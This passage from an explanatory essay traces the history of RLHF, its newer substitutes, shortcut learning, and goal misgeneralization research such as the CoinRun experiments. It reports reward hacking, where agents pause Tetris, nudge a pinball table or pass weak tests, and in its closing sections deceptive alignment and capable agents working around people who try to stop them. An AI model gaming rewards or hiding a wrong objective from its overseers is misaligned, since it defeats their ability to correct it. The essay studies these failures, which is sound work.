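Böhm and colleagues then used the learned reward to train two existing summarizers. In the cleaner test, they changed only the reward, and the average human rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20 out of 3. The test had only 20 articles and three raters, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But the result is good evidence that a group outside the alignment community had found the same solution to the same problem. They do not cite Christiano's paper. They suggested using the approach for translation and dialogue next.

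### From summaries to instructions

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out to fix the problems of the 2019 project. Christiano led the team, which gave long-term concern about misaligned AI as part of its motivation. Both the summarizer and the reward model were GPT-3-style models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers collected comparisons in large batches, which made mistakes easier to catch, and kept in close contact with the raters. Raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

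People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the smaller model's advantage came from writing longer summaries. The comparison also favours human feedback because raters had spent thousands of hours providing it, and the team could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations.

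The team also measured what happens when training optimizes too heavily for the reward model's scores. People liked the summaries more at first, then less, although the predicted scores kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The drift penalty delays this but doesn't prevent it.

OpenAI's alignment team then extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might ask. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the resulting models InstructGPT and trained them in three steps:

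1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts, some written by contractors and some sent in by customers.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons, so the contractors read each prompt once and supplied many data points.
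3. The model practised on about 31,000 customer prompts, using PPO, the reward model and the drift penalty.

This training made the models worse at some standard language tests, so the team mixed in some ordinary text prediction, which reversed much of the decline.

Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 was first given a few examples of what to do. InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often in tasks such as summarizing a given text. These figures combine the effects of demonstrations and comparisons, but raters also preferred the largest InstructGPT 73% of the time to a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations. The later training steps therefore helped considerably, although they also drew on more human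 judgments.

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with much the same method on conversations.

### Did OpenAI credit the language researchers?

Ziegler, Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues generally give fair credit to related work. Ziegler and colleagues cite Nguyen's paper and the Heidelberg study with students, and describe Böhm's work as concurrent, but they do not cite the 2016 work by Sokolov's group. Stiennon and colleagues write that they follow both Böhm and Ziegler, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge the influence of work on translation and dialogue.

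Ouyang's paper gives an incomplete account of the earlier history. It states that RLHF was originally developed for simulated robots and Atari games, and cites Christiano's 2017 paper. A reader who started with Ouyang's paper would not learn about Akrour or Wilson, whose work Christiano's paper said it followed closely.

| Work | Year | Who judged | Separate reward model | General-purpose language model writes the text |
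|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokolov and colleagues | 2016 | A program | No | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 2017 | A program with human-like noise | No | No |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | 2018 | Students | Yes | No |
| Böhm and colleagues | 2019 | Crowd workers | Yes | No |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Contractors | Yes | Yes |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Contractors | Yes | Yes |

### How much sooner did it happen?

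In the replies to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that RLHF was bound to happen sooner or later, though he thought doing it early was valuable. He also thought that imitating good demonstrations worked nearly as well for the products of the time. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

This guess is about when powerful AI will arrive, so we can't use it to work out how much earlier companies adopted RLHF. Christiano was also answering people who thought the research had done harm by making AI more profitable, which gave him a reason to favour a low number. People who cite RLHF as a success of alignment research have a reason to favour a high one.

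One commenter objected that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. The commenter added that Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI, was the only other laboratory to have built its own RLHF system. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because anyone could use it easily. He also argued that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. The commenter did not count Schulman as an independent example, because Schulman also cared about safety.

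DeepMind published Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human preferences, two months before ChatGPT came out, so the commenter was wrong about the other laboratories. But Irving, one of Sparrow's senior authors, had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI. This supports the commenter's broader point that the early RLHF chatbots came from a small, connected group of people.

The discussion then turned to two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, trained to imitate answers that raters had scored highly, and text-davinci-003, trained with PPO and a reward model. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. Another commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in dialogue and ChatGPT clearly better. The comparison can't settle the matter, because the models may have differed in other ways and both learned from human ratings. It mainly tests whether reinforcement learning adds anything once a company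 has those ratings.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023, seemed to offer another test. Some commenters suspected that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. Others blamed poor training data, because Google's LaMDA was trained without RLHF and did not repeat itself as Bing did. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Bing.

### An obvious idea?

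Some people on alignment forums deny that RLHF was an advance. They argue that a person pressing a reward button is the most obvious form of reinforcement learning, since the term comes from animal training. Alignment writers had discussed such a button, and how an AI might learn to exploit it, about ten years earlier. Defenders reply that reinforcement learning's famous successes, in games such as Go and StarCraft, relied on rewards that would fail in more open-ended tasks.

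The critics are right that the idea is old, but a button alone would not have been enough to train GPT-2. In the 2019 project, the model wrote about two million continuations during training, and 5,000 human choices were enough only because they were used to train a reward model that scored the continuations. Learning a reward is a much less obvious idea than using a button, although TAMER and Akrour's work with robots had already done it.

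### What is left of the 2017 recipe

Developers have since found substitutes for each part of RLHF. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Two of those colleagues, Chelsea Finn and Stefano Ermon, had worked on learning from demonstrations before 2017.

DPO follows from the drift penalty. As Ziegler and colleagues had noted, the best possible policy under that penalty is

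π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the last term cancels. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is then

1 / (1 + exp(−β[ln(π(A|x)/ρ(A|x)) − ln(π(B|x)/ρ(B|x))]))

A language model can compute every probability in this formula. If β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the formula gives a 67% chance that people prefer A. A developer can therefore use ordinary supervised training to adjust the language model until the formula's predictions match people's choices. The usual version learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it lacks the continuing feedback that was so important in the 2017 experiments.

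*InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, describes two related methods. Identity policy optimization also learns from pairs of answers but does not assume a reward model. Kahneman–Tversky optimization only needs each answer to be labeled desirable or undesirable, much like the signals TAMER's trainers gave.

A second change was to replace human judges of harmlessness with a language model. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, published in December 2022, the model compares answers according to written principles, and a reward model learns from its choices. People still write the principles, and in the original version they also judged helpfulness.

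In mathematics and programming, a program can often check a model's answer or run its code, and training can use the result as the reward. The Allen Institute for AI named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous with its R1 model in January 2025. It works well where correct answers are easy to recognize, but it brings back the hand-written reward that RLHF was meant to replace. A model can earn such a reward without solving the problem, for example by passing a weak set of tests.

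| Method | Source of the judgment | Separate reward model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | People or an AI model | No | No |
| Constitutional AI | An AI model, and people for helpfulness | Yes | Yes |
| Checkable rewards | A program | No | Yes |

Developers often combine these methods. DeepSeek still used learned reward models for general helpfulness, and the Allen Institute's recipe applies demonstrations, DPO and checkable rewards in sequence. The leading companies publish little about how they train their newest models, so it is hard to say how much each method contributes in 2026. The full 2017 recipe is now one option among several, but learning from comparisons remains useful for qualities such as tone, which no program can check.

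### The verdict on RLHF

Akrour's group had published the method by 2011, and the Heidelberg researchers applied it to language in 2018, when they trained a reward model on people's judgments of translations. Alignment researchers contributed its use on large, general-purpose language models. This changed more than the scale, because a single model learned to follow many kinds of instructions, while each earlier system had been built for one task.

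Alignment researchers' strongest claim is that they sped up industry's adoption of preference learning. The teams behind InstructGPT, Anthropic's first assistants and Sparrow all had safety as a stated aim. The translation and summarization researchers had working methods but did not turn them into a general assistant.

The best evidence that RLHF would not have been long delayed without alignment researchers comes from Google. By January 2022, Google had trained LaMDA to predict crowd workers' ratings of its own replies, and it used the predictions to choose which reply to give. Google already had the human judgments and the learned scores, and lacked only the reinforcement learning. Since a rich competitor had this much in place, alignment researchers probably brought RLHF into commercial use at most a few years early.

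## What did machine learning already know about models that learn the wrong cue?

Goal misgeneralization, the third idea, starts from the observation that a model can learn something its designers did not intend even when the labels or rewards are correct. This happens when the training data fit more than one rule and the model learns one that stops working when the data change. Researchers outside the alignment community had already documented such failures in models trained on photographs, X-rays, text and games, and in 2020 some of these researchers proposed calling all such failures shortcut learning.

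### How a shortcut arises

A set of photographs might show 100 cows, 95 on grass and 5 on sand, and 100 camels, 95 on sand and 5 on grass. A rule that uses only the background (grass means cow, sand means camel) gets 190 of the 200 right, or 95%. In a region where 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, the same rule gets 5% right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Among the training photographs, this rule and the intended one, which depends on the animal, give different answers only on the ten exceptions. Without those photographs, both rules would score 100%, so we couldn't tell from training accuracy which one the model had learned.

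Even with the exceptions, the background is tempting. A classifier that gives each animal a 50% chance every time has an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. One that gives 95% to whichever animal usually goes with the background has a loss of

−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20

The model can therefore cut its loss by about 70% using the background alone, before it learns anything about animals. A large network can then memorize the ten exceptions and reach 100% accuracy on the training data.

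Developers usually check for memorization by testing a model on photographs it wasn't trained on. This doesn't catch the background rule if the test photographs come from the same collection, because the rule scores about 95% on them too.

### A story that probably isn't true

The best-known example is a story in which the US Army trains a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network seems to work perfectly, but then someone notices that all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days, and that it has learned to detect the weather. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story going back to 1992. They differ on whether the cue was the weather, the time of day or the way the film was developed, and none leads to an original source. The essay concludes that the story probably grew out of a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference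 in the 1960s.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment community, retold the story in 2008 and warned that it might not be true. So alignment writers knew about the problem long before they called it goal misgeneralization. The essay also corrects a newer popular story, about a classifier that told wolves from dogs by detecting snow. The classifier was real, but its makers had deliberately trained it badly to test whether people would notice.

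### Datasets that give themselves away

Real evidence was available by 2011, when Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to guess which of 12 popular image collections a picture came from (*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*). This should have been nearly impossible if the collections were fair samples of the visual world. The classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and was still improving as it got more training data. When given only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, it identified the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection had mostly side views, for instance, and another had many racing cars.

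Torralba and Efros then trained classifiers to find pictures containing cars, each on one collection, and tested them on that collection and on others. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with cars above those without. The mean score was 53.4% on the collection a classifier had trained on and 27.5% on the others.

This showed that good results on one collection were a poor guide to results on others, but not that the classifiers used shortcuts. Some collections were harder, and people had labelled them differently. Two of the classifiers for "person" did better on other collections than on their own. Still, the following year, *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) described the problem as well known in computer vision. It proposed learning one set of weights for what all the collections had in common and a separate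 set for the peculiarities of each.

### Familiar animals in unfamiliar places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona ran a better-controlled test in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), using camera traps, which take a picture whenever something warm or moving passes. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 places in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten of the places, then tested it on pictures taken at those same places on different days and at nine new places. The old and new places had mostly the same species, in similar overall proportions.

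| Pictures | Error at familiar places | Error at new places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping the pictures to the animals, which removes most of the background, more than halved the error in both familiar and new places. But the error on cropped pictures was still more than twice as high in new places as in familiar ones, so the background can't be the whole explanation. Each camera also had its own lighting and angle, which cropping doesn't remove.

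The paper opens with a well-known set of cow pictures. A commercial image tagger recognized a cow in an Alpine pasture but not cows on a beach. These three pictures only illustrate the problem, and the paper's evidence comes from camera-trap images. Researchers still use such images to test whether recognition carries over from one region to another, as in *WildIng* (2026).

### X-rays that revealed the hospital

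In medicine, a shortcut could harm patients. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% in Indiana.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on those from Indiana. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

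A model could get most of the higher score just by knowing which hospital an X-ray came from. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the first two systems' X-rays with pneumonia but only 20% of those without. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one had an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily learn this rule, because another network trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time for both systems. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image also helped identify the hospital.

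To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients each. Every set drew half its patients from each system, and 5% of all its patients had pneumonia, but they varied how many of those cases came from each system.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two systems | AUC in Indiana |
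|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When a patient's hospital didn't help predict the disease, the network did equally well everywhere. As the hospital became a better predictor, the network did better on data from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on data from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, because the researchers changed only how well the hospital predicted the disease.

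The network had also learned something about pneumonia. On X-rays from Mount Sinai alone, where identifying the hospital could not help, its AUC was 0.805. In Indiana, it did at least as well as networks trained at a single hospital system, although these comparisons are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The shortcut's clearest effect was to make tests on X-rays from the training hospitals misleading. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues found the same problem during the pandemic. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), they reported that networks for detecting COVID-19 were accurate on X-rays from sources used in training and poor on others.

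### Matching words instead of meanings

Language models learned shortcuts too. In a task called natural language inference, a model takes two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second. "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor", but not "The doctor paid the actor". A model that predicts "yes" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second will get only the latter example wrong.

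*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examined the rule that one sentence implies a second if the first contains all the second's words. In MNLI, a standard training set, this rule gave the right answer in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261. The paper also introduced HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs on which the rule and two narrower versions of it are right exactly half the time. One narrower version requires the second sentence to be an unbroken string of words from the first, and the other requires it to be a complete grammatical unit within the first.

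BERT, then one of the best models, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set, but its accuracy on HANS depended on whether the rule gave the right answer.

| Rule | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken string of words | 99% | 4% |
| Complete grammatical unit | 98% | 16% |

BERT answered the difficult pairs much as the rules would. If it had merely been confused and guessed, it would have scored about 50%. Crowd workers averaged only 76%, but they did about equally well on both kinds of pair.

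BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed, since other tests had shown that it could match verbs to their subjects. McCoy and colleagues therefore mostly blamed the training data. When they added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS and retrained BERT, it got nearly everything right. When they left some sentence types out of the added examples, it handled some of the missing types well and failed completely on others. So counterexamples can remove a shortcut, but a model may learn a narrower one in its place. These results come from 2019 models and are weak evidence about how today's much larger models would do.

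### Finding the cue inside the model

In all these tests, researchers infer the cue from a pattern of errors. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) looked for it more directly by tracing a classifier's score back through its calculations to the pixels that contributed most. The title refers to a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the horse relied on its questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when it couldn't see them.

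The researchers' main example was a classifier that recognized horses. It used a method older than deep learning and was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 images that researchers had used for over a decade. The pixels that mattered most to its answer were often in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Removing the tag greatly weakened the classifier's answer, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

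A deep network trained on the same images made little use of the tag and relied on the horse and rider, so two models with excellent test scores had learned different rules. But the deep network also used a shortcut, recognizing some aeroplanes partly by the padding that the researchers had added to make the pictures square. In these cases the padding was mostly plain blue sky. The researchers missed this when they inspected the pictures by hand, and found it only after grouping the heatmaps automatically.

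### One name for many failures

By 2020, researchers had found dozens of cases of models learning the wrong cue. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued that many of these were symptoms of one problem. They defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions, such as those in the real world.

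They illustrated this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify the objects by position and ignored their shape, so it did very well on new pictures that followed this pattern and no better than chance on pictures that broke it.

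Geirhos and colleagues sorted decision rules into four levels by where they work:

| Kind of rule | Training data | New data of the same kind | Data after a shift | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Fails | Fails | Fails | Any white pixel means a star |
| Overfitting | Works | Fails | Fails | Memorize each picture |
| Shortcut | Works | Works | Fails | Use the position |
| Intended | Works | Works | Works | Use the shape |

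The difference between overfitting and a shortcut is the most useful part of this scheme, because the usual test on held-out data detects only overfitting. To detect a shortcut, researchers have to break the link between the cue and the answer, as Zech and colleagues did with pneumonia rates. The scheme also depends on what the person who set the task intended. If that person had wanted the network to report position, the same network would have learned the intended rule.

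Models don't necessarily learn every available shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a convolutional network would not have learned the position rule, because it applies the same pattern detectors all over an image. They wrote that the rule a model learns depends on its architecture, its training data, its loss function and how its weights change during training. More data of the same kind rarely helps, because it still contains the misleading pattern.

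They also pointed out that a model that relies on a shortcut does learn and generalize, but in a direction nobody intended. Some networks, for example, confidently label an abstract pattern as a guitar because it contains the curves and lines they learned to associate with guitars. Alignment researchers would describe goal misgeneralization in similar terms.

Geirhos and colleagues wrote that shortcut learning was "not a novel phenomenon" and listed earlier names for it or for closely related problems, including dataset bias, learning under covariate shift, anti-causal learning and the Clever Hans effect. Psychologists who study animals call shortcut learning "unintended cue learning". For example, one group of researchers thought its rats could tell colours apart in a maze, but the rats were smelling the paint.

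"Shortcut learning" was therefore a new name, coined within mainstream research, for failures that already had names. The paper did add a classification of rules, and it argued that people working on vision, language and fairness should learn from one another. Critics complain that the alignment community has a habit of renaming things. Mainstream researchers evidently had the same habit, though in this case they listed the old names.

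Their category may be too broad, because it also includes reward hacking, as when a program learning to play Tetris paused the game to avoid losing. Lapuschkin and colleagues described a similar case in which a network playing pinball ignored the flippers and kept nudging the table so that the ball scored repeatedly. In both games the reward was wrong, whereas the labels on the cow and camel photographs are all correct but fit two rules. More varied examples would help with the photographs but not with a wrong reward.

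### Causal confusion

Most of these models only labelled things. A model that acts also influences what it encounters next, so relying on a wrong cue can do more damage. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) studied this problem in behavioural cloning, the simplest way of learning from demonstrations, where a model learns to predict what an expert did from what the expert saw at each moment.

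Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees the whole scene, including the dashboard, can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded driving well, because the light is on in nearly every frame where the driver is braking. The rule is useless when the model itself drives, because the light stays off until the car brakes. If the designers cover the dashboard, the model has to use something else, such as the pedestrian ahead, and it drives better even though it has less information.

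The recorded data don't reveal the problem. Suppose a recording has ten frames a second and the driver presses or releases the brake once every five seconds. Repeating the previous action is then right in 49 frames out of 50, or 98%, but a car that starts with its brake off and follows this rule will never brake.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by training pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations in mountain car, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number on the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's choices on held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. When the networks acted on their own, those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as their counterparts, or failed altogether. In Pong, the network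 with the extra information predicted the expert better but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues had added the misleading cue themselves, so they also cited an earlier driving study by Dequan Wang and colleagues, set in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A model that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that did not, but it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other model. The number of collisions varied a lot, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Two other driving studies had also found that a record of the past made imitation worse.

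De Haan and colleagues proposed learning many possible rules and then testing them. Each rule uses a different subset of the inputs, so 10 inputs give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible rules. They trained one network that could follow any of these rules, and chose among them either by asking the expert about cases where the rules disagreed or by checking how much reward each rule earned. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) objected that they had demonstrated the method only in simplified settings, and that it required further contact with the expert or the environment. This follow-up focused on agents that copy the previous action and trained them from recordings alone.

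Training on human preferences doesn't remove the problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study of three robot tasks in which reward models learned the wrong cues even when trained on large numbers of comparisons. A reward model trained for RLHF can therefore learn shortcuts, which the agent will then learn to pursue. Causal confusion was also still a problem for imitation learning in 2025, when *GABRIL* tried to reduce it by training agents to attend to where human demonstrators had looked.

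### Overfitting in reinforcement learning

Agents that learn from rewards can pick up the wrong cue even without an expert to copy. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding them for moving right. Heatmaps suggested that the agents relied heavily on the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, which change as the character gets further through a level. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could learn to do well on the training levels.

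When the researchers covered the scoreboard during training, the average reward on 11 new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. These gains were two to three times the typical variation between runs (40), so the scoreboard hurt performance. But the gains were only around 10%, and the agents also seemed to use clouds and other background objects, which move backwards as the character moves forwards.

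Song and colleagues then built artificial tasks in which they could change what an agent observed without changing how the task worked. Each observation combined useful information, which was the same in every level, with irrelevant information, which varied between levels. In a simple linear version, they proved that ordinary training leaves the agent partly reliant on the irrelevant information. More irrelevant information increased the gap between training and test performance, while adding layers or making them wider reduced it.

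Other researchers studied how much variety an agent needs in its training. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measured this in CoinRun, a game that alignment researchers later used to study goal misgeneralization. The game's levels are computer-generated, and agents overfitted substantially when they trained on fewer than 4,000 of them. They still overfitted noticeably with 16,000. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that agents generalized well once their simulated training was varied enough, though they overfitted more when they received natural images.

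This CoinRun result was overfitting rather than a shortcut in the terms Geirhos and colleagues later proposed, because the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels. Adding levels is a good remedy for overfitting, but it does much less about a cue like Sonic's timer, which keeps predicting progress unless some of the added levels break the connection. Reinforcement learning researchers often used "overfitting" for both problems. Korkmaz (2024) still treated agents' ability to generalize as an open question in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

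These studies mostly judged agents by the reward they earned in new conditions. But an agent that acts at random can earn the same low reward as one that skilfully does the wrong thing, so reward alone can't distinguish the two.

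## What does goal misgeneralization add to shortcut learning?

Alignment researchers focused on agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue a goal their designers did not intend. They expected this failure to become more dangerous as AI improved. A clumsy agent can cause accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can work around obstacles, including people who try to stop it.

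Alignment researchers made this argument well before they had experiments to support it. Yudkowsky and Christiano were discussing versions of it online by 2016. In 2018, Christiano distinguished "benign" failures to generalize, in which an agent stops behaving capably, from "malign" ones, in which it capably pursues an unintended objective.

A fuller account came in June 2019, when Evan Hubinger and four co-authors posted *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They used the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that searches for actions that serve some objective, much as a chess program searches for winning moves. Training selects a model for what it does, so a wrong objective can survive if it produces the right behaviour in training. In one of their examples, designers reward an agent for reaching doors, and every door in the training mazes is red. The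 agent could learn to look for doors or for red things, and its training score would be the same. Hubinger and colleagues also warned of deceptive alignment, in which a model with the wrong objective behaves well during training so that nobody changes it. The paper was theoretical and did not present a trained system that showed the problem.

Geirhos and colleagues proposed the term "shortcut learning" the following year. The alignment argument therefore predates the term, but researchers had been measuring the phenomenon, as dataset bias, since at least 2011. Alignment writers had mostly argued from evolution instead. Natural selection favours leaving descendants, yet people tend to care more about food and love than about how many children they have. Satinder Singh and three other reinforcement learning researchers had already used that analogy in 2010 to explain why an agent with limited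 experience or computing power often earns more of the true reward when it trains on a substitute reward.

### The coin experiment

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022, first posted in 2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues set out to produce the failure. The team met through AI Safety Camp and gave the safety of highly advanced AI as a reason for the research, so the paper counts as alignment work when judged by stated motive. Lee Sharkey, a member of the team, later worked on sparse autoencoders at Conjecture.

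Their main experiment used the game CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* introduced the original version, in which the agent starts at the far left of each level, the coin lies at the far right, and only the coin earns a reward. The benchmark could measure whether an agent coped with unfamiliar obstacles, but not whether it had learned to get the coin or just to run right, because the coin was at the far right in the test levels too.

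Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels of this kind, then moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. DeepMind researchers later repeated the experiment, and their *coinrun videos* show the agent behaving the same way, dodging monsters until time runs out and earning nothing.

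Measuring how often an agent ignores the coin is difficult because the coin often lies in its path. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. To account for accidental pickups, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin less often than this calculation predicted, so it may not have ignored the coin entirely.

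The original 100,000 training levels had varied in almost every respect except the coin's position. When they also trained the agent with the coin placed randomly in 2% of levels, it became much more likely to go for the coin, and raising that share increased the effect.

The team found similar failures in three other games:

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| A mouse finds cheese that is always in the top right corner of a maze | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
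| The agent finds a yellow line | The maze contains a yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| The agent earns rewards for opening chests, and keys are scarce | Keys are plentiful and chests are scarce | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The gem result is a failure only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and nothing in the training indicated which they meant. In the cheese maze, the team also let the cheese appear anywhere within a region near the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, so a little variety in training does not always fix the problem.

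### Two proxies in one agent

These agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current state. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor.

In CoinRun, the critic gave much higher values to images from the end of a level than to others, and whether a coin was visible made no measurable difference. The wall at the end seemed to matter at least as much as the coin. The researchers then made the wall passable to test whether the actor was heading for it too. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall. The actor had learned something like "move right", while the critic had learned something like "get to the wall".

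This test makes "move right" a more convincing description of the agent's behaviour because it rules out an obvious alternative. It also makes it harder to say that the agent has one goal, since two of its parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

### The formal definition

Langosco and colleagues call the reward used in training the intended objective, R. Goal misgeneralization occurs if an agent still acts capably in a changed environment but earns little of R because it appears to optimize a different reward, R′. In CoinRun, R is a reward of 10 for getting the coin, and R′ could be a reward for moving right.

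To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ. One is that τ came from an agent pursuing some reward r. The other is that it came from a "device", which follows a fixed rule d for responding to what it observes and has no aim. The probabilities of the trajectory under the two explanations are

p_agent(τ) = sum over rewards r of p(τ|r) × η(r)

p_device(τ) = sum over rules d of p(τ|d) × η(d)

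where η is how plausible each reward or rule was before anyone saw the trajectory. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the test environment and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. Bayes' rule then shows which reward it seems to be pursuing:

p(r|τ) ∝ p(τ|r) × η(r)

The team tested this on a 20 × 20 grid. For paths that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, −ln p was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation. If both explanations were equally plausible at the start, these paths almost certainly came from something with a goal. For paths that wandered at random until they reached a memorized route, −ln p was 72 under the agent explanation and 69 under the device explanation, and the probability of a goal was about 7%.

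The definition separates the two kinds of failure in a simple case, but the researchers generated these paths by hand to imitate each kind. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible as environments grow and that it is hard to decide beforehand which rewards are plausible. They did not apply the definition to the CoinRun agent, so "move right" is an informed judgment about what the agent was doing.

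### DeepMind's wider definition

Rohin Shah of DeepMind proposed the name "goal misgeneralization". The 2021 version of the CoinRun research had used another term, as in Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which describes the same failure in nearly the same words. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, then gave a definition that applies to any learning system. A model is capable of a task if a little extra tuning would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting

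- is capable of the intended task,
- does not behave consistently with that task, and
- behaves consistently with some other task.

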